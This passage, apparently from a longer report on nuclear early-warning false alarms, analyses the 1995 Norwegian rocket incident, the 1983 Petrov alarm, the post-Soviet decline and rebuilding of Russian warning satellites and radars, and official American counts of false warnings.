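Forecasters still cannot predict such bursts. The 1967 burst peaked at 1,415 MHz at 19:54, about 74 minutes after the first strong radio emission from the 18:46 flare, and Cliver and colleagues find similar delays in most of the extreme bursts on record. They cite a study that compared the sunspot group behind the 2006 bursts with others and found nothing to distinguish it. A duty officer can therefore recognize a burst only as it happens, and only if an instrument is measuring at the right frequency. The Air Force's present network measures at 410 and 610 MHz, on either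 side of the old BMEWS frequency, but has no channel between 610 and 1,415 MHz. The 2015 burst that disrupted Sweden's air traffic was strongest in that gap, and Marqué and colleagues report that it looked unremarkable on the network's instruments.

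## The 1995 Norwegian rocket in testimony and trajectory analysis

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian rocket and reported it as a missile. Norway had given notice of the launch in a diplomatic note five weeks earlier, but apparently nobody had passed it on to the operators. A day after the alarm, President Boris Yeltsin told journalists that he had turned to his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some writers have since ranked the episode as more serious than any false alarm of the Cold War.

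Russia has never published the details of what happened that morning, so the evidence consists of the rocket's path, which outsiders can analyze, and testimony. Most of the people who testified either had no part in the events or had something to gain from a particular version of them.

### The rocket and the notice

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket about 21 meters long. Norwegian and American scientists launched it at 06:24 GMT from the Andøya Rocket Range, on an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew north on a very steep path. Published figures for its peak altitude range from 1,400 to 1,500 kilometers, and EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, gives 1,453 (903 miles). Higgins reported in the *Independent* nine days later, in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, that it came down in the sea off Spitsbergen after 23 minutes.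 The range had launched some 600 rockets since 1962, but none as big.

Norway's foreign ministry announced the launch on December 21, 1994, in a note to the embassies in Oslo that listed three rockets and the areas where their stages would fall. A separate notice went out on the international network for air traffic control. On the day of the launch, the Norwegians radioed the time and place to ships and informed regional air traffic controllers. Higgins adds that a Russian scientist was visiting the range that morning.

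Even so, the note would have been an imperfect warning for a radar crew. It allowed for a launch between 5 a.m. and noon on any of 27 mornings, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. It mentioned that the Black Brant had four stages but gave neither its size nor its altitude. The most useful detail was that the last stage would fall in the Arctic Ocean between Spitsbergen and the North Pole, which an officer could have compared with the radar's prediction.

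Nobody has established what happened to Norway's note about the launch. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) reports a claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military, and a US senator's claim that it got lost in the mail. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the command center above them, most likely never received it. Someone may also have read the note and filed it as a routine launch, without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than earlier ones.

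The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but the agreement did not apply to scientific rockets, and Chatham House notes that Norway and Russia had no such system between them. The people launching the rocket in 1995 did send a warning, whereas nobody had told the radar operators at Moorestown about a Titan test from Florida in 1962. But the 1995 warning had to pass through an embassy, a ministry and a military bureaucracy to reach the radar operators.

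### What the radar could see

The radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, is about 735 kilometers east of Andøya. At that distance the curve of the Earth hides everything below an altitude of roughly 30 to 40 kilometers. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated what the radar would have detected above that altitude and compared it with the flight of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines.

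The Black Brant's first two stages dropped away too low for the radar to detect. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried the empty casing up into view. There it trailed the rocket at about the same distance and speed as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The climbing fourth stage matched the altitude and speed of a Trident during its second-stage burn. The rocket then shed its nosecone at about the same altitude and speed as a Trident does. The radar's resolution was too low to show the size of these objects, so the operators had only their positions and speeds.

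Forden and colleagues had no Russian radar data or software, so their analysis shows what the radar should have detected, not what appeared on a screen. They call it a "near certainty" that the Russian computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a pattern. Wright (2015) repeats this as a fact in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*. The inference is reasonable and agrees with what Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, recalled soon after the incident. He said that a civilian and a nuclear missile "look practically the same" early in flight, according to a *Washington Post* article by David Hoffman reprinted in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998).

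Sokolov also said that on the best trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometers, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is about 1,850 kilometers from Andøya, but his point holds, since a rocket with that range could have reached the city if aimed there.

*The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) says a commander reportedly mistook the falling stages for additional warheads. This is harder to reconcile with the analysis, because only one discarded stage and the nosecone should have been high enough to detect. Someone may still have misread those two, but the factsheet includes neither the commander's name nor a source.

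### One missile as the start of an attack

The launch location made the track more alarming. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command and former American missile launch officer, explains in Frontline's interview *bruce blair* that the Russian military always takes an unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously, because Trident submarines sometimes patrol there. Russia based its own missile submarines on the Kola Peninsula. Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Russian nuclear briefcase, estimated that the rocket could have hit the peninsula in five or six minutes.

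A single missile made more sense as preparation for a larger attack than as the whole attack. If a warhead exploded high above the atmosphere, its radiation would knock electrons off atoms in the air below, much as the X-rays from the 1967 flares did, but far more strongly. The ionized air would absorb or bend radar signals, so radars couldn't pick out missiles behind it. Forden and colleagues found that the Black Brant crossed the path that American ICBMs would take from their main bases to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have released several warheads to explode in a pattern and hide the main attack. Western officials later suggested another fear, that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion would disable Russia's command system.

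This possibility undermined the check that had exposed earlier false alarms. In 1960, and with the Titan in 1962, officers dismissed the warning because the computer predicted no impact on their territory. But an attacker who wanted to blind a radar would not need to aim at the ground in Russia. A predicted impact in the Arctic Ocean would rule out an attack on Moscow or the submarine bases, but not an explosion before impact.

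### When the track cleared Russia

The fourth stage burned out 93 seconds after launch, and from then on the rocket coasted on a fixed path. In principle, a computer could have fitted an arc to the track almost immediately and found that it ended in the Arctic Ocean.

The resemblance to a Trident probably delayed this. A Trident has three stages, so an operator who believed he was watching the end of its second burn would have had to wait to see whether a third followed, because it could still change where the warheads went. By a rough calculation, it would have been clear three or four minutes after launch that no third burn was coming. After six minutes, when Devyanin thought the rocket might already have hit the Kola Peninsula, it was more than 1,000 kilometers up and still climbing.

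Ruling out a high-altitude explosion took longer, because the operators had to wait until the rocket had passed the places where one would have been useful to an attacker. The rocket peaked about 12 minutes after launch. This fits the reports Forden and colleagues cite that the Russians followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. Wright also gives about ten minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* gives about eight.

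No Russian log is public, so these figures come from later accounts. They agree with the physics well enough to support a timetable in which the direct threat to Russia disappeared within a few minutes and the remaining doubt within about ten.

### The alarm at the radar station

Most accounts of the episode claim that the radar raised an alarm, that the alarm reached Yeltsin while the rocket was in flight, and that somebody seriously considered launching Russian missiles. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

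There was almost certainly a radar alarm. Sokolov, who commanded the radars, said that a duty officer had reported detecting a ballistic missile launched from Norwegian territory. He had some reason to make his troops look alert, but less reason to admit that nobody had told them what the missile was. An early-warning officer also described the detection to the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997, according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Russian and Western accounts.

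Accounts differ on whether a person or a computer raised the alarm. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in October 1997 that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the warning then went automatically to the top of the chain of command. In Devyanin's account, the operators made the decision. They knew they might be reprimanded for a false alarm, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, the West German teenager who in 1987 had flown a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed beside the Kremlin. So they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and the general on duty passed the report on for similar reasons.

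Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he was relying on what others told him. Devyanin knew the equipment well, but there is no sign that he was on duty that morning, and his account of the operators' motives is probably secondhand too. Both could be right if a computer identified the missile and officers decided how to report it.

The alarm very probably went further than the radar station. At 13:46 GMT that day the Russian news agency Interfax, citing a military source, reported that Russia had shot down an incoming missile, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, so the source was badly informed, but someone in Moscow had evidently heard about the launch. *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (McKevitt, 2026) describes a frantic hour, beginning about seven hours after the rocket had fallen into the sea, in which governments,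 journalists and currency traders tried to find out what had happened. McKevitt also says the radar technicians spotted the rocket in the afternoon, which confuses the time of the alarm with the time of the news story.

### What the briefcase does

The Cheget is the briefcase terminal that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have. According to Hoffman's article in the Congressional Record, it was designed in the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike from Europe or nearby seas and wanted to react faster. It entered service around the time Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, and officials said he never used it in a real alert.

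According to Devyanin, the duty general receives a warning on a terminal called Krokus and passes it to Kavkaz, a communications network of cables, radio links and satellites. Kavkaz then sets off an alert on all three briefcases, and the holders can confer by telephone while they follow the missile on their screens.

Podvig adds several steps where officers might stop an alarm. The radar station reports to the early-warning army's command center, which passes the report to the air defense forces and then the General Staff. The duty officer there contacts the leaders only after checking the alarm. Podvig thinks the system may send a warning of a massive attack up the chain automatically, but it has a separate category for a single target.

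The briefcase cannot fire a missile. Podvig writes that in peacetime the communication system is physically unable to carry a launch order. If the leaders agree that an attack may be under way, they can use their terminals to send a preliminary command that enables the system to carry one. The launch order is a separate step, and the military has to transmit it. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* describes the Cheget as holding the launch codes for Russia's arsenal, which makes opening it sound much closer to a launch than it is.

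### Did the alarm reach Yeltsin?

Yeltsin made his announcement on January 26, during a visit to the provincial town of Lipetsk. He said that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, had immediately contacted the defense minister and the generals, and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He also suggested that somebody might have been testing Russia, because the media kept calling its army weak. Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, boasted that three tracking stations had followed the rocket, and hoped that foreign observers of the war in Chechnya would notice.

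Both men held briefcases, so they knew the truth better than anyone else who has spoken about it. But they also had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya and the story could show that its nuclear forces still worked. The Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* made this point as early as January 27, and Higgins reported a week later that some Western military observers in Moscow thought Yeltsin might have invented the story.

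Parts of what Yeltsin said cannot be literally true. He claimed that within a minute the military knew the rocket's speed, its path and where it would land. One minute after launch, the last motor had not yet burned out, so nobody could have known where the rocket would land. He also could not have followed a live track from the beginning, because the alarm first had to travel from the radar to his briefcase. He may only have been speaking loosely.

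Podvig suggests instead that officers showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked on the day after the launch, citing a message Bruce Blair sent him in 2014. A demonstration would explain one oddity, since a recording can run from beginning to end and a live alarm cannot, but this is only suggestive. Podvig also writes that no disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed that the terminals were used on January 25. He cites an oral history workshop on the incident that Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear risk, wrote up in 2015.

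Podvig once believed otherwise. In the 2000 article, he and his co-authors wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. Five years later, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he still thought the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he told Russia Matters that it had probably reached the command center of the early-warning army but was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin. The change makes his view somewhat more credible, because he was abandoning a position he had published. His case still depends largely on how the system ought to work and on the lack of confirmation from a very secretive institution. People who know that the briefcases were active may not have talked.

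Sokov and Devyanin are the main witnesses on the other side. Sokov wrote that the automatic warning included Yeltsin's briefcase, and Devyanin said that the command system was operating in "combat mode". Both gave their accounts after Yeltsin's announcement had been reported around the world, and either may have used it as a starting point. Devyanin's testimony is more valuable because he could have heard from the engineers who maintained the terminals. But he had designed the briefcase, so he had a stake in the story of its first use.

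*Izvestia*'s sources said in 1997 that the Strategic Missile Forces were then trying to take over part of the early-warning system, and that the incident let its existing commanders show the president how useful they were. This would have given those commanders an institutional motive to send the alarm up to Yeltsin on the day, but also to arrange a demonstration afterwards.

The claim that the alarm reached Yeltsin during the flight is therefore unproven, and more likely false than true. Releasing the Kavkaz network's records for that morning would settle the question.

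### Was a launch considered?

The most alarming judgment comes from Peter Pry, a former CIA official, who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He argues at length in *War Scare* (1999) that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a threat that seemed real. The passages quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) draw on Yeltsin's own announcement, Devyanin and a Russian journalist. Pry may have known more than he could publish, but his published argument depends on Yeltsin's account.

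James Woolsey, another former CIA witness, was more restrained. He told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, short of a full strategic one. He had stepped down as CIA director two weeks before the launch, so he was no longer in charge when the agency's analysts first assessed the event.

Accounts also differ on whether the alarm reached the missile forces. Blair told Hoffman in 1998 that a signal had gone out to raise their readiness. Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch crews. The *Smithsonian* article says submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for a nuclear response, but gives no source. Neither Blair nor Sokov was in a position to see the orders, so the question remains open. Even if Blair is right, raising readiness is a precaution, like SAC's order to taxi in 1961.

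The popular image of a countdown probably comes partly from a magazine illustration. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), an article in *Scientific American*, included a minute-by-minute "Timeline for a catastrophe", labeled as an extrapolation from the events of January 25. It describes what might happen in a similar case, not what happened that day. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page, which lists other work by Blair among its sources, the Russians recognized their mistake perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. That deadline would have mattered only if the leaders meant to launch before the attack arrived, and the only thing they had to respond to was one missile heading away from them.

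Russia Matters quotes a 2013 book in which Joseph Cirincione, an American nuclear policy analyst, says he believes senior officers advised Yeltsin that he had to launch. No Russian witness describes such advice. Podvig notes that the most the leaders could have done was send the preliminary command, and that no account suggests they did. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a leading Russian military research institute, told the *Post* that nobody would decide to launch because of a single missile and that the incident posed no danger, "none at all". Dvorkin had an interest in defending Russia's reputation, and his confidence that leaders would refuse to launch even after a warning of a massive attack is hard to share. But he and Podvig agree on the narrower point about a single missile, and nobody has produced evidence against them.

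There is thus no good evidence that anyone seriously considered a launch. When Russia Matters asked Podvig to rate the incident against others, he gave it about three out of ten. That seems fair, and the incident rates above zero mostly because a routine experiment set off the alarm so easily.

### What ended the alarm

The rocket's trajectory was the main reason to judge it harmless. The early-warning officer told *Izvestia* that no extraordinary action was necessary because the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen. He was defending his own unit, but his explanation fits the physics.

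The absence of other launches also helped. Forden argues in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming, because Russian satellites still watched the American ICBM fields around the clock. If an explosion over the Arctic was supposed to hide missiles from those fields, they had to be in the air soon, and the satellites showed none. But Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) notes that the satellites did not cover the oceans, so Russia could not exclude an attack by other Trident submarines. That may be why the officers kept following the rocket after it was plainly not going to land in Russia.

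Under the procedure, the operators at Olenegorsk did not have to decide whether Russia was under attack. They could report a missile they could not identify and leave the judgment to people with more information. This makes their behavior look better than it does in accounts in which frightened crews nearly start a war. If Devyanin is right about their motives, they passed the alarm on because they feared blame, and the chain of command above them was designed to handle such alarms.

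Analysts often also credit political trust. Wright says that low tension made Russian military leaders skeptical, and Chatham House mentions that Russia and the United States had agreed in January 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other. The explanation is plausible, since a surprise attack made no political sense in 1995. But no officer who was on duty has said that trust influenced him, and Yeltsin first reacted in public by suggesting that somebody might be testing Russia. Trust probably made it easier to wait for more data, but it did not prevent the alarm, and there is no way to know how long the doubt would have lasted in a crisis.

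Common Dreams goes further and argues that Russia might have launched its missiles if the rocket had flown during a crisis. The satellites' blind spot over the oceans would certainly have been more worrying then. But the rocket's path and the satellites' view of the American missile fields would have been the same, so the argument holds only if Russia's leaders would have ignored both.

### Notification after 1995

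Five days after the launch, Moscow attributed the alarm to a "misunderstanding" that must not happen again, and said Norway had followed normal procedure. Podvig writes that Norway then updated its notification procedures. American officials familiar with a later plan for a joint Russian-American warning center told Forden that in 1995 such a center would only have helped pass on the launch notice.

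In January 1999 Norway launched another research rocket. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*, Norway again notified Russia, and a spokesman for the Strategic Missile Forces announced the same day that Russian sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it was no threat. The foundation concluded that communication between the Russian ministries had improved, and perhaps also the computers' ability to tell friend from foe. The first conclusion is safer, because a crew that knows a research rocket is coming can recognize it with the same computer that raised the alarm in 1995.

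## Russian missile warning after 1991 from satellite orbits and radar coverage

When the Norwegian rocket set off the alarm in January 1995, Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. Podvig calculated from the satellites' orbits that by March 1999 they left the fields unwatched for almost five hours a day. Researchers outside Russia have since followed the system's decline and partial recovery by tracking its satellites and mapping where its radars point.

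### What an orbit reveals

The elongated orbits of the Soviet Oko satellites took them from about 600 kilometers above the southern hemisphere to almost 40,000 kilometers above the northern one. A satellite slows down as it climbs, so each one spent most of its 12-hour orbit high above the northern hemisphere.

Podvig calculates that a satellite could see a burning missile against black space only when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. That point is high enough that a line of sight sloping down at 12 degrees passes the missile without hitting the ground behind it. Each satellite was in position for about six hours a day, so constant coverage required at least four. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several would see the missile fields at any moment, because direct sunlight or a reflection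 from clouds could blind one satellite but was unlikely to blind them all.

A satellite keeps this view only if it completes exactly two orbits for each turn of the Earth, or one in about 718 minutes. The Earth's bulge at the equator shifts the satellite's ground track west by about 0.13 degrees a day. Controllers therefore began with a slightly shorter orbit of 717.5 minutes, which moved the track east by about 0.25 degrees a day and more than canceled the westward drift. The orbit then lengthened by about 0.008 minutes a day. (Podvig writes that it shortened, but his other figures make sense only if it lengthened.) At 717.75 minutes the track turned back west, and after 70 to 90 days the controllers fired the engines to shorten the orbit again.

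A graph of an Oko satellite's orbital period over time shows a sawtooth pattern as controllers correct its orbit. If the pattern stops, the controllers have lost the satellite or given up on it, and it drifts out of position within months. Podvig used this method to determine that Cosmos-2312 stopped working in December 1997. The graph cannot show whether a satellite's infrared sensor still works, so some of the Oko satellites he counted as working may have been useless.

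The radars are easier to find because they are so big. A Hen House radar, the main Soviet type of the 1970s, has antenna faces 200 meters long, each covering a sector about 30 degrees wide. Podvig measured the direction of each face on satellite photographs that an American government agency had put online. At Olenegorsk the faces point at compass bearings of 293 and 323 degrees, so together they cover 278 to 338 degrees, which includes the direction of the Norwegian launch site. Repeating this for every site gives a map of the gaps between sectors. The map does not show each radar's range or whether the radar is switched on.

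### The alarm of September 26, 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, the Oko computer reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Forden and colleagues found that the satellite Cosmos-1382, the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were lined up at that moment. Their best guess is that high clouds over Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 control station, telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He understood that an American attack would be massive, and Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he adds that he doubted a genuine warning could have passed all 28 or 29 of the computer's checks so clearly, and that another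 group of operators had registered no missiles. He still put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50, and felt relief only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened.

Petrov had no power to start a nuclear war, though many people believe he prevented one and the BBC states that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation. He may not even have been able to hold back the warning. According to an editor's note in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), the alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically. Podvig writes on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that it would still have had to pass at least three higher levels of command, the same ones that stood above the radar crew in 1995. Even if all of them had believed the warning, he argues, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command that makes retaliation possible,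 and nobody would have launched until nuclear warheads exploded on Soviet soil. Podvig is certain that someone higher up would have recognized the error, which is harder to accept because Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false was part of the information they had. The radars on the Soviet border could also have exposed the error, but only about 15 minutes before the missiles were due. Podvig still praises Petrov for contradicting a computer that its designers trusted more than they trusted its operators.

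### From ten satellites to none

In May 1984 an Oko satellite took up a position in geostationary orbit, where it stayed above one point on the equator and could watch the American missile fields all day from a second angle. Forden and colleagues think the 1983 alarm prompted the deployment. The Soviet Union had registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, two years before the alarm, which complicates their explanation. However, it had reserved the position for a new type of satellite and then filled it with an old one, which would be consistent with a hurried fix.

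The constellation reached full strength in December 1987. Its later history, by Podvig's counts, was as follows:

| Date | Working satellites | View of the American missile fields |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 to 1996 | usually eight or nine in elongated orbits, one geostationary | continuous, from several satellites at once |
| March 1998 | three in elongated orbits, one geostationary | continuous but unreliable |
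| March 1999 | three in elongated orbits | nothing for almost five hours a day |
| December 1999 | four in elongated orbits | continuous, but from one satellite at a time |
| May to September 2001 | none | nothing |
| December 2002 | one in an elongated orbit, one geostationary | unreliable |
| February 2015 | none | nothing |

In 1999, three satellites each covered about six hours a day, or about 18 hours in total. That left a gap of about six hours, close to Podvig's more exact result.

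The worst failure came on May 10, 2001, when a fire at the Serpukhov-15 ground station destroyed a building and cables, and the station lost contact with all four satellites. This was a common-cause failure, like the break at the relay station in 1961, because four satellites in separate orbits depended on one control station. A few days later the Military Space Forces announced that they had regained control with help from other stations. Podvig saw from the orbits that this was at best half true, since all four satellites had stopped maneuvering and were drifting out of position. The station resumed work on August 20, and one satellite began to return to its position in September, but Russia lost the other three.

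Russia was slow to replace its early-warning satellites. It had two or three in 2007, 2010 and 2013, according to headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*. It lost its only geostationary one in June 2014 and had none left by February 2015. Russia had planned to start launching a new type, called Tundra, in 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Missile Detection Capability Limited by Satellite Launch Delays*. Technical problems delayed the first launch until November 2015, so no Russian satellite could detect a missile launch for at least nine months.

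### Radars on the wrong side of a border

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, five of its eight sites with working dedicated warning radars ended up outside Russia: Skrunda in Latvia, Mukachevo and Sevastopol in Ukraine, Balkhash in Kazakhstan and Gabala in Azerbaijan. Several newer radars were unfinished. The Soviet Union had already given up one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia because it violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed new warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward.

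Latvia wanted the Russians out, and it had the unfinished new radar at Skrunda blown up in May 1995. The old one stopped working in August 1998 under an agreement with Russia. Skrunda had covered the North Atlantic, where American missile submarines could patrol. After it closed, only a missile-defense radar near Moscow covered some of those waters, and Podvig estimates that it would detect a launch two to four minutes later than Skrunda. That was a serious loss because a submarine missile's short flight leaves little time to check a warning.

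To fill part of the gap, Russia resumed building a radar at Baranovichi in Belarus. It lost the other foreign sites one at a time. It stopped using the Ukrainian radars in 2007 and 2008, suspended operations at Gabala in December 2012, and closed Balkhash in 2020.

The missing Krasnoyarsk radar mattered less. Podvig argues that the only American missiles able to use the gap it left in radar coverage were submarine missiles in the Pacific, which were unlikely to be used in a first strike because they were not accurate or powerful enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. His argument is reasonable for a planned surprise attack, but it would not help an officer interpret a single unexplained object from that direction.

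### Whether gaps make a mistake more likely

A gap in satellite coverage can remove the means of disproving a false alarm. Forden counts four serious false alarms between 1979 and 1995, two American and two Russian. He argues that officers held back in three of them because the satellites showed no mass launch, although for 1995 he infers this from Russia's coverage at the time. If another research rocket had alarmed the radar crews during the five blind hours in 1999, they could not have taken the lack of a satellite report as evidence against an attack. Only one satellite was watching for the rest of the day, so Russia had also lost the second viewing angle that protected it against a repeat of the 1983 false alarm.

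Podvig reaches the opposite conclusion. In his view, the Soviet system had always had too many gaps for commanders to depend on it for a quick launch. Its main task was to detect a massive attack, and Podvig thought it could still do that even in 2002. Commanders did not need it to detect a single missile or a small attack, because they expected enough of their forces to survive one and retaliate. He reasons that officers must have known the system was getting worse and given its reports less weight, so there was almost no chance that one of its errors would lead to a launch.

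The argument depends on whether decision-makers knew how bad the system was. The officers at Serpukhov-15 certainly did, but the president and the defense minister may not have, because the Military Space Forces announced in 2001 that they had regained control of satellites that were in fact drifting away. Commanders who distrust their sensors may also behave differently in a crisis, when they would expect an attack to come through a blind spot.

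The record gives Podvig some support. The two best-known Russian alarms did not happen when the system was at its weakest. By his list, seven Oko satellites were working in September 1983, and the constellation was close to full strength in January 1995. Neither he nor Forden names a false alarm caused by the later decline. This evidence is weak, since Russia rarely publishes its false alarms and tension was fairly low during the worst years of the decline.

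### The joint center

The United States and Russia planned to make up for the gaps by sharing data. In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to exchange warning information. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together with data on missile launches from both countries.

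The Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) never opened. The usual explanation is that Russia and the United States could not agree on taxes and legal liability for the American contribution. By June 2006, Podvig's blog had a post titled "JDEC? What JDEC?"

Forden's criticism helps explain why neither side pushed harder. The planned site was an old schoolhouse nearly an hour from central Moscow, and Russians familiar with the negotiations told him that the center had no military significance. His more basic objection was that Russia would never believe the United States would pass on evidence of its own attack, so an American officer's assurance that nothing was happening would be worthless if Russia suspected one.

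This objection is convincing for an American attack but less so for accidents like the one in 1995. Notice that a research rocket will launch from a given place is useful even from an adversary. But an hour's drive and a second bureaucracy are a lot to add for that, and a direct line to the radar command might have worked as well.

Forden thought American help should instead make Russia more confident in its own sensors. The United States had a chance to do this in 1999, when it offered to help finish a radar at Mishelevka, in Siberia, if Russia agreed to changes in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar was never finished, and Russia demolished it in 2011.

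### New radars, and a forecast that failed

In his 2003 article, Podvig thought it safe to assume that Russia would never have a radar network able to give early warning of an attack, since building one would be prohibitively expensive. He was wrong, largely because Russia's economy recovered. Ryabikhin's paper for the Nautilus Institute describes heavy spending on rearmament once the money was available.

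The new radars belong to the Voronezh family. The first, at Lekhtusi near St. Petersburg, entered service in December 2006 but did not begin combat duty until 2012. Four warning radars began combat duty in 2014 and three more in 2017. Podvig wrote on his blog that he expected coverage to have no gaps after that. One of these radars stands at Yeniseysk, near the abandoned Krasnoyarsk radar. As of 2026, *Early warning* lists 11 Voronezh radars at eight sites, all on Russian territory.

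The recovery weakens Podvig's reassuring argument. He expected officers to discount warnings from a system they knew was failing, but they have less reason to discount those from a system with new radars all around the country. A better network also gives them more ways to recognize a false alarm. Which effect is larger depends on how Russia's leaders would use a warning, which is much harder to observe than the state of the radars.

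### How many Tundra satellites work

Hendrickx explains in *EKS* that Tundra is the name of the satellites in elongated orbits, while Kupol, or "dome", is the whole system, including planned geostationary satellites and the ground stations. Analysts believe that Tundra satellites, unlike Oko, can pick out a missile against the Earth's surface and can therefore watch the oceans as well as the American missile fields. Four satellites are probably enough to cover all possible launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full system of ten.

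Russia has launched six Tundra early-warning satellites, four of which were working in January 2024. In March 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reported that Cosmos-2546 had apparently stopped working late in 2024, leaving three. In December 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reported that two more seemed to have failed, judging by their last orbit corrections, which were in March and July. Only Cosmos-2552 still appeared to work.

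Other satellite watchers objected, and on January 1, 2026, Podvig withdrew the conclusion on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026). His test had worked for Oko satellites, which had to hold their positions precisely to see missiles against space, but Tundra satellites don't need to hold theirs as precisely. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogs satellites, noted that the four newest satellites still reached their highest points over nearly the same longitudes, whereas the two oldest had clearly drifted. Scott Tilley, who listens for satellites' radio signals, found that the highest points of all four had begun moving west together around September 2025. Four satellites are unlikely to fail in the same way in the same month, so he thought controllers were moving them to positions that are easier to hold. He also picked up their usual radio activity.

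Podvig found these arguments fairly convincing, but he still suspected that satellites without regular corrections were not healthy. He expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but by late August his blog had published nothing more about the satellites. The best public estimate for late 2026 is therefore that four Tundras, less than half of the planned system, may be working. The evidence for four is better than the evidence for one, but radio signals and a steady orbit do not prove that a satellite can still detect a missile.

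### The radars that Ukraine attacked

On May 23, 2024, Ukrainian drones struck and apparently damaged both Voronezh radars at Armavir in southern Russia. Three days later there were reports of an attack on another Voronezh radar at Orsk, near the border with Kazakhstan. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), outside observers did not know as of August 2026 whether the Armavir radars were working again or whether the Orsk radar had been damaged. *Early warning* lists all three as operational, but it does not mention the attacks and seems to reflect the radars' formal status.

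In February 2009, a year after Russia ended its arrangement with Ukraine, Podvig's blog reported that the Armavir radar filled the gap, presumably the one that the Ukrainian radars had left to the south. If both radars at Armavir are still out of action, Russia may have no radar to check a satellite's report of a missile from the south.

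## How often warnings were false in official counts and published lists

Russia has never published a count of its false alarms. American officials have released several counts of American ones. The counts range from seven in 17 years to dozens a day, mostly because the officials counted different things.

### Alarms, conferences and faults

The largest numbers come from individual radars. In the summer of 1958, according to Wainstein and colleagues, 12 SAC aircraft crossed the DEW Line in 73 test flights, and the main search radars detected every one. The same radars set off the 9,750 alarms of which the evaluators judged 14 percent genuine, leaving about 8,400 false alarms in four months, or 67 a day. A radar sensitive enough to detect every aircraft also reacts to clouds and ice.

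For missile warning, a more useful measure is how often officers had to confer about what the sensors showed. Hart and Goldwater obtained the figures for 18 months:

| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

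Officers held most of the routine conferences to discuss harmless events that the sensors had picked up, or because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor and it might produce odd data, so these conferences had little to do with false alarms. The 147 conferences on possible threats, about two a week, are a better count of the warnings that somebody had to take seriously. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, the next level, and none led to a missile attack conference, the highest.

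Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in 1980. Hart and Goldwater give no reason for the increase, but new equipment may have contributed. NORAD had brought a new computer system into use in 1979, and the Air Force expected to finish its second Pave Paws radar in April 1980.

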